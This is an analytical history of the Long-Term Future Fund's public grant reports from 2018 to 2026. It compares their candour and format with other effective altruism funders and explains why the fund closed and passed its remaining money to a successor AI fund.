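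Two of the November ratings can be inferred from Sempere's totals, assuming he used the amounts the fund had published. Nearly all the grants were for whole thousands of dollars. The grants that did better than expected add up to $178,500, and only the unconference's $4,500 can produce a total ending in 500. Likewise, the total for grants that did as well as expected only works if it includes the summer school's $21,000. So Sempere seems to have thought well of both events, which fits his remark to a reader that grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what they promised. The other three November grants were for round sums that could belong in several categories, and he may not have rated Gooen's at all, because Gooen had suggested the study.

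## How far the report shaped later public funding reports

Sempere could review the November 2018 grants more than two years later because the managers had published each grant's purpose and their reasons for making it. Their report was probably not the model for the fund's later, much longer ones, though. Other funders had explained their grants one by one for years, and the candid format that people associate with the fund first appeared in April 2019.

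### What was new in November 2018

Beckstead had explained all his July 2018 grants together, but the new managers gave a reason for each grant, said how many small projects had applied, and estimated how much more they could give. Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) also offered to answer questions when they shared the report on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions*.

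The November report explained each grant, which the July report had not done, but the practice was older. Beckstead had explained his one grant in 2017, and Lewis Bollard, who managed the Animal Welfare Fund on the same platform, was already explaining the grants in whole rounds. In EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018), Bollard divided $750,000 among 17 groups and wrote a paragraph on almost every one. He admitted that he was recommending $20,000 for an Indonesian group "without further diligence" because someone he greatly respected had vouched for it.

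Bollard was even more candid in EA Funds' *June 2018* (2018). He gave $500,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors and stopped raising money for itself once it had $1.25 million. He was confident that it would reach that limit without his grant, so the grant might only free other donors' money for the charities it recommends. He was fine with that because he liked those charities. The November managers wrote nothing comparable about MIRI.

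Open Philanthropy had earlier gone further in explaining its grants publicly. According to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it generally published an in-depth writeup of most grants until September 2016, and it saw value in including its reservations. It then stopped doing this by default. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, argued that near-complete openness suited GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, better than it suited a foundation. Public writeups also took a lot of staff time. Programme officers had used the same document to recommend a grant internally and explain it to the public, but other staff now wrote the public version separately.

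The most original parts of the November report are the number of applications and the estimate of unmet demand. Bollard often discussed whether a particular group could use more money, but he did not say how many groups had asked or how much more he could have given in total.

### The EA Meta Fund follows

The clearest evidence of influence comes from the EA Meta Fund, the renamed community fund that Beckstead had also managed. Its new committee made eight grants worth $129,000 that November. According to the index of the EA Forum (2018), the Meta Fund's post appeared on 3 December, a day after the Long-Term Future Fund's. The Meta Fund's managers wrote that they were posting their report on the Forum "following the Long Term Future Fund", and the rest of their introduction repeats the earlier one almost word for word.

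They copied the decision to post on the forum, but probably not the way the report was written, because the Meta Fund's report had already been public for a few days, according to EA Funds. The two reports may have influenced each other, since Matt Wage sat on both committees. But CEA had told donors to expect more detailed writeups from the new teams, which is enough to explain why both committees gave a reason for every grant.

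The Meta Fund's report was also about three times as long. For the $45,000 grant to 80,000 Hours, the managers listed ten points, including an estimate that one more adviser could speak to around 300 more people a year, so a donor could see what the money might buy. However, the managers said they had considered risks and reservations but would not discuss them in the report.

Posting grants on the forum became regular practice. Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019) posted the Meta Fund's grants there a year later. Sarek, Beck and colleagues (2020) did the same for the Animal Welfare Fund in *Animal Welfare Fund grants August 2020*. That fund had previously been Bollard's, but by 2020 it had a committee.

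CEA also arranged public question sessions with several of the committees for 20 December 2018. In the Long-Term Future Fund (2018) session, Habryka said he had spent about 12 hours investigating applications for the November round. He expected about half of the fund's money to go to established organisations, while another manager expected 50% to 70%. The November report had given a single figure of 60%, so its readers could not have known that the managers disagreed.

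### What April 2019 added

The managers' next report took a different approach, giving each grant roughly three times as much space. The EA Forum index lists its reading time as 46 minutes, compared with three for the November post. It was about fifteen times as long, but the managers recommended 23 grants instead of five.

The managers also stopped writing as a group. Usually, the manager most enthusiastic about a grant wrote and signed the explanation. Habryka wrote fifteen, Wage four, Zhu three, Toner one, and Fallshaw, the chair, none.

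Habryka wrote most of the report's candid passages. He thought funders in the movement gave too little feedback to both the people they funded and those they turned down, so he tried to set out his real reasons and biggest hesitations, and enough of his general thinking for readers to predict his future decisions. He wrote that for some grants there were "more publicly defensible" arguments, which he had not given because they had not driven his decision.

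Habryka's explanation of a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner is a good example. Turner was a doctoral student in computer science who wanted more time for research on AI alignment. He worked on impact measures, which are ways of defining how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers can limit side effects. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had read mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly, begun tackling open problems before he had mastered all the background, and sought criticism early.

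Habryka then explained that he had decided on the grant because other alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's results. Without their support, he would probably have recommended less money or none, because he feared drawing attention away from better approaches. He did not name these researchers, so donors still had to take part of the case on trust. But donors could see which part, and could disagree with Habryka about impact measures.

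Habryka also disclosed personal connections to grantees. He lived in the same group house as Connor Flexman. CFAR, which was to receive $150,000, was technically his employer because it handled operations for LessWrong. He thought working in the same building made him slightly hesitant to criticise individual staff harshly. His long case for MIRI, however, did not mention Fallshaw's work there.

The other managers wrote much less. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. He wrote that he found all three's research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. One of the three had co-founded a company with Zhu and been its chief technology officer, which Zhu mentioned as a qualification and not as a possible conflict of interest. Toner's only explanation was two sentences long. Sempere, who found some of the fund's reasoning opaque,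 may have had entries like these in mind.

The managers published their recommendations before CEA had checked them, so readers could also see where CEA disagreed. The Long-Term Future Fund later reported that two of the 23 grants had not gone through. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout. CEA turned it down on legal grounds, then turned down a revised version because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor paid for her project instead. The other was $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning. CEA was still considering that grant when a private donor paid for the books.

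The table compares what each report told donors.

| Report | Reason for each grant | Doubts about particular grants | Number of applications | Estimate of unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, July 2018 | No | No | No | No |
| Animal Welfare Fund, June 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund, November 2018 | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| EA Meta Fund, November 2018 | Yes | Left out on purpose | No | No |
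| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Yes | Yes, mostly Habryka's | No | No |

The managers dropped the two most original parts of the November report in their next report, in April. The April report was unusual for its stated doubts, which had more in common with Bollard's writing than with the managers' own first round. It was therefore more a fresh start than an expansion of the November report. However, at least one reader, commenting on the April report, welcomed the fund's move towards more transparency and a broader set of grantees, and cited the November report as part of that trend.

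### The cost of being open

The November post drew six comments and the April post drew 242. One commenter called the April post exceptionally transparent and more informative than a typical GiveWell report. Another disagreed with some of the grants but thought much better of the fund after reading the explanations.

The first commenter also warned that Habryka had to defend 14 detailed writeups against trivial, uncharitable and sometimes rude objections. A manager who gave two vague sentences would have had an easier time, so managers could learn from the comments to write less. Another commenter agreed, and suspected that earlier hostility was part of why EA Funds had struggled to find qualified managers with enough time. They suggested asking fewer, more important questions and spending at least as much time on the good grants as on the bad ones.

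Someone else proposed paying a manager to answer questions, because the community was relying on the goodwill of whoever held the post. Habryka replied that he was unpaid and that money would make little difference to almost anyone on the committee. He said he would be rewarded if donors came to trust the fund more, or if someone found a flaw in his reasoning. Asked later whether he could keep this up, he said he was "quite happy" with the reception, but was short of time and put off a fuller answer until the next set of writeups.

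The discussion led Habryka to correct one of his criticisms of the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool, England, that gave free accommodation to people working on effective altruism projects. With the applicant's permission, he had published his feedback, including a concern that the hotel's founders had been too eager for press coverage. The founder replied that *The Economist* had approached them and published despite a request for more time, and that a reporter from *The Times* had turned up at the door when he was expecting a phone call. Since then the hotel had turned down about 20 press requests. Habryka added a note that he now thought his point was mostly false, though he still believed something had gone wrong. If he had kept the feedback private, the mistake could have counted against the hotel in later rounds without anyone noticing.

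### Shorter reports after 2019

The managers kept the April format for one more round. In EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), they also listed applicants they had recommended but did not end up funding, for instance because another donor had funded them.

The November 2019 round paid $466,000 to 15 grantees, but Habryka (2019) explained the grants only briefly because the managers had been busy with restructuring, fundraising and a debate about the fund's scope. He planned to publish fuller reasons within a few weeks of the forum post, which appeared on 5 January 2020. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), he wrote that the pandemic had upset his plans and the longer writeups had not appeared. His new writeups were also less detailed, and he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add.

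The commenters in 2019 had worried that hostility would end the detailed reports. The managers did not mention hostility when they explained why the November 2019 writeups were short. The detailed reports depended heavily on one part-time volunteer, and the writeups got shorter when he had less time.

Along with the November 2020 *Long-Term Future Fund* report, which covered ten projects and up to $355,000, the managers published an account of how they made decisions and held another question session. They again compared application numbers between rounds, reporting that they had tripled. But they had also heard that detailed public reports might put people off applying, and they did not name the recipient of one grant. A funder's published doubts can harm a student more than an established organisation, because they may appear at the top of any search for the student's name.

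Public reports continued after that, including one for April 2023. In November 2023, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) took an approach closer to that of the 2018 estimate of unmet demand. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund by then, described invented applications that fell just below its funding bar, each modelled on one to three real ones. This let donors see what kind of work extra money would pay for without exposing real applicants.

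Other funders do not appear to have followed the April 2019 model. The Animal Welfare Fund still published regular reports, including EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026), but it had explained its grants well before the Long-Term Future Fund's reform. Open Philanthropy wrote little about most of its largest grants. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of its 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and for 23 of them the main text was a single paragraph, considerably shorter than the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up of its $30,000 grant to Turner.

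Detailed reports also become harder to write as a fund grows. EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, by the time it closed. If every grant were explained at the length used in the April 2019 report, the explanations would take about 27 hours to read. Listing grants in a public database takes far less work, but does not explain why they were made.

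### Sharing applications

A commenter on the November 2018 report pointed out that small groups lose more from a failed application. Funders can reduce that loss by passing applications on to each other. In December 2018, when asked how the fund differed from CEA's EA Grants programme, Habryka said people could apply to both, and the two teams would try to work out which was better placed to judge the application. They did this for the AI Safety Camp in April 2019. The fund made the grant, and Habryka published the other programme's concerns alongside his own.

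In 2026 the managers did the same on a much larger scale. With the applicants' agreement, they sent almost all current applications to Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started, where several funders consider the same projects. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. The method came from other grant programmes, and there is no evidence that the 2018 discussion led to it, although Habryka was involved both times.

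### Why the fund closed

Parikh gave the managers' reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund began, few others made grants for AI safety. Since then, several funders had set up large programmes, and people expected AI company employees to give away billions of dollars. Parikh thought the field mainly lacked people who could spot important ideas that others had missed, rather than hours for evaluating applications. He also thought that full-time grantmakers get too little contact with the actual work to become good at spotting such ideas. He and his colleagues also had other projects that they considered more valuable.

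The fund's place inside CEA also caused difficulty, because many of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally awkward or risky for CEA's reputation, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. Over time he had begun to limit which grants he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work under it. CEA's refusal of Lee's grant in 2019 was an early example of this conflict.

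About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, waived the 5% in fees it would have charged on the money, so that it would not profit from a decision he had helped to make. A commenter approved but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

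The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and focuses on early-stage work on AI risk, usually with grants below $150,000. It accepts applications at any time. Its team promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, with overall figures and explanations of a representative selection of grants. The fund would leave private grants out of the database but count them in the totals.

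Parikh decided not to hand over the old name along with the seed money. He thought the fund's track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement", and that a new team using the name would start with a reputation it had not earned.
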